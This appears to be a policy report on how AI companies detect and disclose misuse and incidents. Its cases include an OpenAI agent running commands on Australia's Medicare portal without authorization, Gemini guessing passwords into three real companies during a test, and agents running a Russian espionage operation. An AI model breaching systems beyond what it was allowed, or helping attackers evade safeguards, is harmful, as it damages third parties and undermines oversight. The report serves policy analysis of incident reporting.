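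OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs that followed the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Detection therefore took at most 54 days and notification at least another 29, or 83 in total. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84, from 18 June. The difference is probably due to time zones, since it was still 18 June in California when the agent got in.

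OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. It wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that it could brief the agency's security staff. Staff checked the inbox only once a day and missed the email that day, so they didn't see it until the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Services Australia also has a security operations centre that works around the clock, and someone there might have read the email within minutes if OpenAI had sent it to them.

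The warning then moved slowly through the government. After a weekend, staff began checking whether the vulnerability was real. They confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for cyber defence and electronic spying, the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the *Guardian*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public the next day.

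ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. The dates mostly support his criticism, but the government was mainly responsible for the 13 days between the email and the public announcement. An official review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, divides the responsibility similarly. It finds that the initial timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure were "inadequate". It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Because officials were unsure whether an attack by a company's stray agent was something new, they did not consider its wider implications early.

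#### Gemini and the three companies

In May 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, gave Google's Gemini a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve information from a fictional company. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one real company's system and used credentials from a public repository to get into two others. Gemini stopped each time after reaching a real company's system.

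A spokesperson for Irregular said the company notified all relevant AI labs in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. This was seven to eight weeks after Irregular's notice and around four months after the break-ins. Google says it contacted the three victim companies but has not said when, so they may have known in early August or only in September.

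Google explained its silence by saying the episode was not "misalignment", meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), the company called the break-ins a case of mistaken identity in which the model "acted appropriately". The distinction may matter to researchers who study why models misbehave, but it is a poor reason for withholding a report, because an organisation needs to change a password that someone has guessed, whatever the motive.

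| Case | Detection delay | Notification delay | Further wait for the public | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip in Philadelphia | About two to three months | Two weeks or so | Days | Anthropic did not notice the tip |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 13 days | OpenAI found the break-in late, then finished its investigation before writing |
| Gemini's break-ins | Until late July at the latest, for Google | Unknown | Unknown; the public learned seven to eight weeks after Google | Irregular's notice took time to reach Google, which then saw no need to disclose |

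A reporting deadline would have had a different effect in each case. If reports had been due within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and the Philadelphia police would have heard a week or two earlier. In the Gemini case, the effect depends on whether the 72 hours start when the tester finds out or when the AI company does. If the rule covered only AI companies, weeks could pass at a contractor before the 72 hours began.

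### Private channels

Private channels can be faster than published reports because the sender does not have to write for the public or keep an investigation hidden from the attacker. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers risks to public safety and national security, so a warning about a virus researcher would fit better than one about invoice fraud. Outsiders know little about how often members use it or how long a warning takes to arrive. Non-members must rely on other channels.

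In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI and cybersecurity. It explains what a company should include in a voluntary report and how the agency may analyse the information and pass it on to partners in government and industry. The playbook mainly covers the security of AI systems themselves, but a company could use the same contacts to report a customer who was attacking a hospital.

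The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and power companies have long had similar centres, where members exchange warnings about attacks on their industry. An AI centre could connect AI companies with the sectors that criminals attack, which an agreement among AI developers cannot do. However, no published account of the misuse cases in the table above describes a warning that came through such a centre, the Forum's agreement or CISA's playbook.

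OpenAI has privately sent a tip to Anthropic, and WhatsApp has sent one to OpenAI. The companies do not say whether these tips went through a formal channel or between investigators who knew each other. They also do not say when the tips were sent, so it is unclear how quickly companies share what they find.

In October 2026, the voluntary practices of NIST, the NSA and CISA gave developers a new way to send the three agencies information about control incidents and near misses. The same month, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer notes that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force is also looking at jailbreaks, in which users trick a model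 into ignoring its rules, so its process could cover some misuse that the three agencies' practices leave out. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure is not a statutory deadline, and there is no public record yet of how companies have responded.

A company can also write directly to the people affected. OpenAI now does this for its control incidents, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It notifies people on a rolling basis, so the owner of one damaged website does not have to wait until OpenAI has reviewed every other case. It starts with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed someone else's website, and by late September it had notified dozens of organisations. OpenAI still decides which cases qualify, and it did not count the attempt on the Australian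 Institute of Health and Welfare, which it judged to be consistent with public access.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to write early

OpenAI waited to report the Australian case because it wanted to give the government a full account. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, quote the company as later admitting, "We should have shared preliminary findings sooner". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the access and the company's response.

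An apology made under political pressure is weak evidence about what would have been best, and the government that criticised OpenAI had its own failures to explain. The content of the September email to Services Australia is better evidence. The most useful information in it was that outsiders could run commands on the agency's server without a password. Services Australia could have begun checking and repairing the flaw in August without knowing why the agent had exploited it or how many other websites OpenAI would find in its review. While OpenAI investigated, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

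An unfinished investigation is still a good reason to be cautious about some claims. Early accounts of the Hugging Face break-in gave a motive that METR's investigators later revised. False alarms also take time to check, since Services Australia needed several days and its own penetration testers to confirm even a correct warning. If AI companies sent a notice for every suspicious event in billions of runs, agencies would soon have more warnings than they could check. A company therefore needs some evidence that a particular organisation is affected before it sends a notice, but not a complete explanation.

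Reports usually don't need to wait for attribution. A ministry that has lost passwords to a spy has to change them whether the spy works for Russia or China. CERT-UA published its LAMEHUG advisory after a week, with only moderate confidence in its attribution, and the technical details were just as useful to defenders. Knowing who is behind an attack can sometimes help a victim guess what the attacker wants next, but that information can follow in an update.

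Police sometimes ask a company to keep quiet while they watch a suspect or collect evidence, and many American laws on data breaches allow a delay for this reason. No such request appears in the published accounts in the tables, so it is impossible to tell how often one explains a late report. These requests justify delaying publication more than they justify delaying a confidential warning to a victim, although a victim who suddenly changes every password may also alert the attacker.

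Warning the attacker is most dangerous while an operation is still running. If Anthropic had published file fingerprints during the Russian spying operation, the group's AI agents could have rebuilt the programs before many defenders had searched for the old versions. But once a company bans the attacker's accounts, the attacker knows that someone has noticed, so secrecy loses much of its benefit. This risk did not arise in the three control incidents, because they involved no attacker.

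Companies may also delay reports because of legal risk, a reason they are less likely to mention. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as to other developers. A company's lawyers may prefer to wait until every sentence is legally safe. A short notice reduces this problem because it can leave out the causes, though it still establishes when the company knew.

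Most of these considerations favour sending a short private notice first and updates later. The first message to Services Australia could have named the affected server, given the time of the access, described the flaw and stated that OpenAI did not yet know whether the agent had taken personal data. It would also have needed to include a contact who could answer questions and, just as important, to reach someone who would read it. Publication could have followed once the agency had fixed the flaw.

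Australia may make some of this compulsory. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that the country will require AI companies to report hacks, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It doesn't set a number of hours or a starting point for counting them. If the count starts at discovery, the rule would have applied to the last 29 of the 83 days in the Medicare case. Detecting the agent in the 54 days before that depended on monitoring, and OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the agent's activity and called staff to review it urgently.

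## Reports to police and child-protection hotlines

Some misuse reports concern an identifiable person who may be about to kill someone or is abusing a child, so the recipient may have to act within hours. AI companies decide for themselves when to tell the police about threats of violence, but US law requires them to report images of child sexual abuse to a national hotline.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

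On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and wounded several others, according to Ali in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The dead were the shooter's mother and brother, five students and an education assistant.

OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting. An automated system had flagged the account, and staff then considered whether to tell the police. The Republic reported that the test at the time was whether the case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees looked at the case and some wanted to contact the police,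 according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm that is campaigning on the case. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

Victims' families are suing OpenAI for negligence, and their complaints quote some of the conversations. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes one from spring 2025 in which the shooter told ChatGPT that she had thoughts of a mass-casualty attack and enjoyed them. In others, she mentioned access to firearms, asked whether to attack a shopping mall, and later wrote that she would. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was taking this seriously but would not call the police.

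One side selected these messages, and what OpenAI's reviewers could have known depends on which ones were sent before the June ban. At least one exchange took place six months before the shooting, after the first account was closed. It probably came from a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. The ban had therefore not stopped her from using ChatGPT, and the police did not know about either account.

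The imminence condition works for a threat to attack a school tomorrow, but someone who prepares for months may not meet it until there is little time left to intervene. Users also rarely tell a chatbot the target, weapon and date of an attack.

OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria by the time of the shooting. O'Leary wrote in a letter on 26 February that "several months ago" the company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers no longer needed to see a target, means and timing in the conversation, and OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. But she did not mention in the letter that OpenAI had re-examined accounts banned under the old criteria. If it had applied the new criteria to recent bans, it might have reported this account before the attack.

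At the request of Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the country's police. It promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. Its published wording has become firmer. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police, but OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk.

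On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company gave no breakdown. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that it also gave no earlier figure for comparison. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many referrals the police considered worth pursuing. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

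British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Witnesses to the shooting have filed their own suits, which the province's premier blamed on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province's argument depends on what the police would have done with a tip eight months before the attack. They might have found weapons, or they might have interviewed a teenager who denied everything and had committed no crime.

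### Canada's bill

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots through a new Digital Safety Commission. The bill was still in committee on 5 December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

The first-reading version of the Canadian bill does not require chatbot companies to report threats to the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company must also give the Commission a digital safety plan that describes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. The plan must state how many notifications the company made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The company publishes the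 plan but leaves out the circumstances and any other information about a notification that could prejudice an investigation. The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

If the bill had been in force in June 2025, ChatGPT would have had to break off any conversation in which the shooter stated an intention to kill. OpenAI could still have lawfully decided not to call the police, but it would have had to explain its criteria for a broader group of cases, because the bill refers to "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" and does not mention imminence. The Commission could also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, by GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

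British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, had argued in March for starting with full disclosure of companies' safety policies and how they enforce them. The bill largely takes that approach to police referrals. Disclosure would let the public and the Commission see that a company's threshold for police referrals was too high, but perhaps only after someone had been hurt.

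### Other companies' tests

OpenAI's test is more specific than those of its main competitors. Google's long-standing policy on user data lets it give information to the authorities when it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Under its rules on violent content, written for its social networks, Meta works with the police when there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither policy requires the danger to be imminent, but both leave the company to decide what to do. Anthropic promises in its threat reports to share intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which gives users little idea of when it would report them.

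These voluntary referrals differ from answers to police requests. Under its data request policy, OpenAI (2025) gives police a user's conversations only if it receives valid legal process, such as a warrant, or believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. But the police can only ask about someone they already suspect. The American frontier AI laws don't require a referral in a case with eight deaths, since their threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

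### How a lower threshold affects the police

A company that lowers its threshold for referring users to the police finds more dangerous people, but it can also send far more false alarms. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are preparing an attack. With a strict threshold, the company refers 30 of the 100 and one in every million harmless users, or about 100 false alarms. With a low threshold, it refers 70 of the 100 and one in every 20,000 harmless users, or about 5,000 false alarms. If each referral takes the police ten hours, the lower threshold increases their work from about 1,300 hours to about 50,700.

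| | Strict threshold | Low threshold | Low threshold with expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats referred | 30 | 70 | 63 |
| Real threats missed | 70 | 30 | 37 |
| False alarms | 100 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share of referrals that are real | 23% | 1.4% | 11% |
| Police hours | 1,300 | 50,700 | 5,630 |

The strict threshold flags only one harmless user in a million, but it still produces more false alarms than real threats because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. The low threshold finds 40 more dangerous people but produces 4,900 more false alarms, or about 120 for each additional real threat. Police who receive 70 false alarms for every real threat may start to treat every report as routine.

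The last column adds a review by experts who dismiss 90% of the false alarms but also, by mistake, 10% of the real threats. Compared with the strict threshold, the company finds 33 more dangerous people and raises 400 more false alarms, about 12 for each additional person found. A company that wants to lower its threshold therefore needs good reviewers as well as a good classifier. OpenAI uses mental health experts in difficult cases, which could have this effect, but it has not published the error rates that would show whether it does.

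False alarms also harm the people the police visit. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could cause a young person "distress" if officers arrived unannounced. This is a reasonable argument for careful review, but it is weaker in a case where employees had already read the conversations and some wanted to call the police.

### The CyberTipline

Reporting child sexual abuse material usually involves less prediction. Possessing or sharing such images is a crime in itself, so the company doesn't have to guess what a user will do next. Companies that provide online services in the United States must report apparent cases to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation. A report passes through six steps:

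1. The company learns of the material. US law does not require it to search, but many large companies do. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers and hash-matching among its methods. Hash-matching compares a file's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known images, so it cannot recognise an image that someone has just generated.
2. The company files a report as soon as reasonably possible. If a very large company knowingly and wilfully fails to report, it faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex.
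3. The company chooses most of the report's contents. A useful report includes the file, the user's email address and network address, the time of the upload, and whether an employee has looked at the file.
4. The company keeps the material for a year so that the police can obtain it.
5. NCMEC's staff work out where the user probably is and make the report available to the police there, in the United States or abroad.
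6. The police identify the user, often by ordering an internet provider to reveal who was using the network address. If nobody at the company has looked at the file, they may also need a warrant to open it, because some US courts treat opening it as a new search.

A report can fail at the third step even if the company has obeyed the law. If the report contains an image but no account, network address or source, NCMEC's staff cannot locate a suspect and may not know which police force to contact.

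### Why the count of AI-related reports rose

NCMEC's count of reports connected with generative AI has grown very quickly:

| Period | AI-related reports |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 485,000 |
| All of 2025 | More than 1 million |

These figures cover much more than abuse images made with AI. They also include reports of people who upload existing photographs to a chatbot, people who ask for illegal images and are refused, and material that companies find in data collected to train their models.

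Amazon's reports about training data account for most of the increase. The *New York Times* reported in July 2025 that Amazon had filed about 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of that year. That leaves at most about 105,000 from everyone else, which still exceeds the total for 2024, but by much less than 485,000 does. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon was also responsible for the vast majority of the more than one million reports in 2025. The company had compared training data, some of it from the public web, with fingerprints of known abuse images, and said it removed the matches before training its models. Because those images were already known, the matches are poor evidence of how much new material people are making with AI.

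NCMEC told Bloomberg it could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not include the images' sources. Amazon replied that it did not have this information for data from third parties and had warned NCMEC about the problem when it set up a separate reporting channel in 2024. It also said it deliberately used a cautious threshold, which produced false positives. NCMEC said the AI-related reports from other companies contained information it could pass to the police. If so, most of the AI-related reports in 2025 were useless to investigators, though NCMEC gave no exact number. Recording each image's web address during collection would have made such reports more useful, because a hotline could then have asked the website's host to remove the image.

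OpenAI's reports relate more closely to what people do with chatbots. It sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. Some may concern people who tried to make abuse images, and others people who uploaded existing ones. Reports rose almost eightyfold, but as with banned accounts, this does not mean that abuse rose by the same amount.

### The privacy objection

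To look for the 100 dangerous people in the example, the company has to scan the conversations of all 100 million users. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend, and most conversations about violence are lawful, including those about crime novels, history homework, or anger that soon passes. Al-Sibai reported in the magazine *Futurism* that many users were furious when OpenAI described its scanning and police referrals in 2025. Critics also fear that people troubled by violent thoughts will stop talking about them, making it harder to direct them to help.

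Bill C-34 could strengthen the incentive to scan. An article in the Epoch Times, which a Canadian civil liberties group republished, argues that unclear duties and large fines would encourage companies to monitor users more closely. The bill does not require companies to report users to the police, but a company may do more than the law requires to avoid a fine. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the main rights the bill engages.

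Defenders of referrals point out that AI companies already scan conversations for fraud and hacking, and that employees usually read only the ones the software flags. Reporting a credible threat therefore adds little surveillance. But it can have more serious consequences for the user than losing an account, because a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to their door.

A case from before the current chatbots shows that a user can suffer lasting harm even after the police clear him. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin because a doctor needed to see an infection. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore his account, which held years of emails and photographs. No rule required the company to restore it.

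Another defence of reporting compares AI companies with therapists. In many American states, a therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person has a duty to protect that person, even if this means breaking confidentiality. People accept this exception because it is narrow. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding, whereas an AI company often has only the text of a conversation with a stranger. The comparison supports reporting clear threats against particular people more strongly than reporting everyone whose messages sound disturbing.

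Making scanning compulsory would also be legally risky for the United States. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches restricts the government, not a company that searches its own service by choice. If the law forced companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government and exclude the evidence they found without a warrant. This is a major reason the CyberTipline law requires companies to report what they know about but not to look for it. A similar rule for threats of violence would have applied to OpenAI in June 2025, when its employees had already read the conversations, but it would also give companies a reason to look less.

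At least some people who plan violence stay on a service that scans their conversations. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, returned to ChatGPT with a second account after OpenAI banned the first. Some critics argue that scanning is futile because dangerous users will move to open-weight models, and careful criminals may well do so.

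## Data formats for misuse reports

NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports because they lacked the source of each image. Reports about hacking and fraud can also arrive in time but lack a field the recipient needs, or contain it in a form the recipient's software cannot read. A data format is an agreement about which fields a report has and how to fill them in.

### What recipients do with a report

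Recipients mainly use misuse reports to block attacks, search for past victims, compare cases, and count them. Each of these tasks needs different fields in the report.

| Task | Example from the invented phishing case | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block | An email provider rejects messages that contain the malicious program | An exact value, such as a file fingerprint; the dates when it is valid; confidence |
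| Search | The driving school's technician looks for the criminal's server in old logs | An exact value; the first and last dates of use |
| Compare | Another AI company looks for customers who work in the same way | The attacker's steps in a shared vocabulary; the model and tools |
| Count | A ministry estimates how many firms lost money to AI-assisted phishing | A case number; dates; the type and size of the harm; links to other reports of the same case |

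Blocking an address requires more confidence than searching for it, because a technician who searches for the wrong address loses a few minutes, while a bank that blocks the wrong one may cut off its own customers. The two server addresses that AWS published with dates in February 2026 were enough for a search, but they would not have helped the ministry, which needs to know how many victims there were and whether another report already covers them.

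### Formats for cyberattacks

#### STIX and TAXII

STIX, a standard that the industry body OASIS maintains, describes threats as objects and relationships. An object can be an attacker, a malicious program, a victim or an indicator. A relationship connects two objects, for example a group and a program it uses. An indicator for the criminal's server would look roughly like this, without the identifiers and creation dates that STIX also requires:

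```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "name": "Server that receives stolen passwords",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '192.0.2.10']",
  "valid_from": "2026-03-02T00:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-03-23T00:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 85
}
```

The address is from a range reserved for examples. A security product compares the pattern with network traffic and can drop the indicator after three weeks, when the criminal gives up the server. Confidence runs from 0 to 100.

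TAXII is the protocol for delivering STIX objects. A national CERT can run a TAXII server with a collection of indicators, and its members' software checks the collection regularly for new ones. Since nobody has to copy addresses out of an email, a bank can block a malicious server within minutes of the CERT adding its address.

#### MISP and the traffic-light markings

MISP is an open-source platform for storing and exchanging threat data. Users create an event for each case and add attributes to it, such as addresses and file fingerprints. The same server would look like this as an attribute:

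```json
{
  "type": "ip-dst",
  "category": "Network activity",
  "value": "192.0.2.10",
  "to_ids": true,
  "Tag": [ {"name": "tlp:amber"} ]
}
```

The "to_ids" field marks the address as suitable for automatic detection. An analyst who is less sure can set it to false and still record the address. Users can also attach larger descriptions, such as a profile of a known attacker, which MISP organises into collections called galaxies. They can use tags to record further judgements, such as a credibility rating on the Admiralty scale, where 1 means that other sources have confirmed the information (MISP, 2026).

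The tag in the sample is one of the Traffic Light Protocol's markings, which limit how far a recipient may pass information on:

- TLP:RED is for the named recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for the recipient's organisation.
- TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients who need the information to protect themselves.
- TLP:GREEN is for the wider security community, but not for publication.
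- TLP:CLEAR has no limit.

These markings work only if recipients respect them. They also affect who benefits from a warning. If the AI company in the phishing case sends the server's address to the CERT as TLP:RED, the CERT cannot pass it on to the 400 firms without the company's permission.

#### MITRE's two catalogues

An address is of little use for comparing attackers, because two groups that work in the same way will use different servers. Analysts compare techniques instead, using codes from MITRE's catalogues. ATT&CK covers cyberattacks in general, and ATLAS covers attacks that involve AI systems. A typical entry consists of a code and a name:

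```
ATT&CK   T1566       Phishing
ATLAS    AML.T0054   LLM Jailbreak
```

ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI. The test scenarios that MITRE (2026) developed alongside it, for example, began with hidden instructions for organisations' chatbots. But ATLAS also has codes for misuse, such as generating deepfakes. Google's May 2026 report has one table of ATLAS codes and another of ATT&CK codes. The security company Sophos separates misuse of AI from attacks on AI more clearly, with a branch for each in its working taxonomy.

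Shared codes make comparison easier, but analysts can still code the same attack differently. MITRE's entry for the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Guru and colleagues counted 30, including three that MITRE's entry lacks: logging in to other computers remotely, exploiting flaws in remote services, and packing stolen data into archives. MITRE worked from published accounts, whereas Guru and colleagues had Anthropic's own records. The code for obtaining AI is also broad. MITRE used it for the spies' access to Claude Code, and Google used it for attackers who registered AI accounts automatically.

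The catalogues also change. MITRE's entry for the espionage campaign lists the documentation that Claude wrote during the attacks under *Generate Content* (2026), a technique that MITRE added in March 2026. In April, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 of ATT&CK split the tactic "Defense Evasion" in two. Guru and colleagues used version 18 and found that tactic in 84.4% of the accounts they studied, so nobody can compare that figure with one based on a later version without recoding the accounts.

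MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) describes version 20 of the catalogue, which added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. These additions may partly close the catalogue's gap in covering AI agents that run several stages of an attack, but a list of techniques still cannot show whether a person or a model chose each step.

### Formats for AI incidents

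The formats for AI incidents are more useful for comparing and counting incidents than for blocking misuse. Sidhu and colleagues compare three of these formats and propose their own template. The three come from the OECD, the European Commission and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Format | Main fields | Problem for misuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | 29 criteria, including the system's use and autonomy, the cause, the harm and the groups affected | Little that a security product could block |
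| AI Incident Database | Title, description, date, alleged developer, deployer and victims, and linked news reports | Usually limited to what the press knows |
| CSET's proposed components | Type of incident, harm and its severity, technical data, those affected, and context | Asks for documents about the model, which do not describe what the user did |
| EU template | Product identification, dates, what went wrong and the likely cause | Assumes a malfunction and focuses on harm to users |
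| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Report stage, dates, model and version, harm to users and others, suspected causes | No field for the attacker or for indicators |

The EU template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", but nothing went wrong with the chatbot in the phishing case. It wrote the polite invoice reminder its user had asked for. The template also has a field for a serial or batch number, which makes sense for a medical device but not for a conversation. Its focus on users is a bigger problem, because the user in a misuse case is often the criminal, and the victims may never have used AI.

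The OECD framework suits misuse better. It lists intentional misuse as a possible cause and distinguishes AI systems that caused harm directly from those that contributed to it. It also covers many groups of victims, such as children and businesses. CSET's proposal covers harm in more detail, including how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it, though a reporter may not know either in the first week.

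Sidhu and colleagues deal with that problem by allowing initial, follow-up and final reports under one case number. Reporters mark each date and damage estimate as known, estimated or unknown. This would suit an AI company that knows when it banned an account but can only guess when the attack began. However, the template defines the end of an incident as the moment the system returned to normal functioning. In most misuse cases the system never stopped working normally, so a company might enter the date of the ban, the date of the last theft or nothing at all.

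The AI Incident Database has a simpler structure, in which editors link one or more reports to an incident. Incident 1054, its entry on Anthropic's March 2025 threat report, covers a propaganda service, an attempt to break into security cameras, a recruitment fraud and a beginner's malicious software. Anyone who counts incident numbers will count these four separate cases as one.

### One espionage case in two formats

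The Russian spying operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 shows what each type of format preserves. According to Anthropic, the group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents registered domains, sent phishing emails, watched for successful break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operators mainly adjusted the instructions that controlled these workflows.

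A short STIX version could look like this. The identifiers are simplified, and the server address is again an example.

```json
[
  {"type": "intrusion-set", "id": "intrusion-set--1",
   "name": "GTG-20006"},
  {"type": "tool", "id": "tool--1", "name": "Claude Code"},
  {"type": "malware", "id": "malware--1", "name": "GiftDrop",
   "malware_types": ["remote-access-trojan"], "is_family": true},
  {"type": "identity", "id": "identity--1",
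   "name": "Ukrainian government bodies", "identity_class": "class"},
  {"type": "indicator", "id": "indicator--1", "pattern_type": "stix",
   "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '192.0.2.20']",
   "valid_from": "2026-06-01T00:00:00Z"},
  {"type": "relationship", "relationship_type": "uses",
   "source_ref": "intrusion-set--1", "target_ref": "tool--1"},
  {"type": "relationship", "relationship_type": "uses",
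   "source_ref": "intrusion-set--1", "target_ref": "malware--1"},
  {"type": "relationship", "relationship_type": "targets",
   "source_ref": "intrusion-set--1", "target_ref": "identity--1"},
  {"type": "relationship", "relationship_type": "indicates",
   "source_ref": "indicator--1", "target_ref": "malware--1"}
]
```

If this file contained real values, a ministry's security software could load it and block the server without anyone reading Anthropic's report. But the file links GTG-20006 to Claude Code with the word "uses", which would also link the group to a simple password-guessing program. It does not record that agents rebuilt the group's malicious programs by themselves whenever a security product detected them. An analyst could add that in a free-text description, but software cannot easily compare or count such descriptions.

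The main OECD fields produce a very different record:

| OECD field | Entry for GTG-20006 |
|---|---|
| Dates | Start unknown; Anthropic stopped the operation between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| System and use | Claude, for researching targets, phishing, building malicious programs and sorting stolen data |
| Autonomy | High: agents ran whole workflows, and people adjusted their instructions |
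| Interacting systems | Several AI agents and the group's own platforms |
| Role of the AI | Contributing factor |
| Cause | Intentional misuse |
| Harm | Loss of privacy, and theft of government and commercial data |
| Those affected | Governments, drone manufacturers, hotel guests, and at least two former senior Ukrainian officials |
| Extent | Email from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African authority |

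A policymaker would learn more from this table than from the STIX file, while a network technician would find nothing in it to block. Both versions also lose or distort some of what a reader might want to know:

| Detail | STIX | OECD fields |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and malicious programs | Kept | Lost, or buried in free text |
| Model version | Room for it, but Anthropic named only model families | Missing for the same reason |
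| Account behaviour | No standard object for prompts or sessions | Free text |
| Safeguards bypassed | At most an ATLAS code, such as "LLM Jailbreak" | Free text about failures of the model or system |
| Degree of autonomy | Free text | Kept |
| Harm to people | Names the victims but says little about the harm | Kept |
| Confidence in the attribution | A number, which the encoder has to choose | Free text |

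Some of these gaps come from Anthropic's report and would remain in any format. Anthropic wrote that its hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but it did not say which versions GTG-20006 used or explain how the group got past Claude's safeguards. Another AI company would want both details, because they could show whether its own models have the same weakness.

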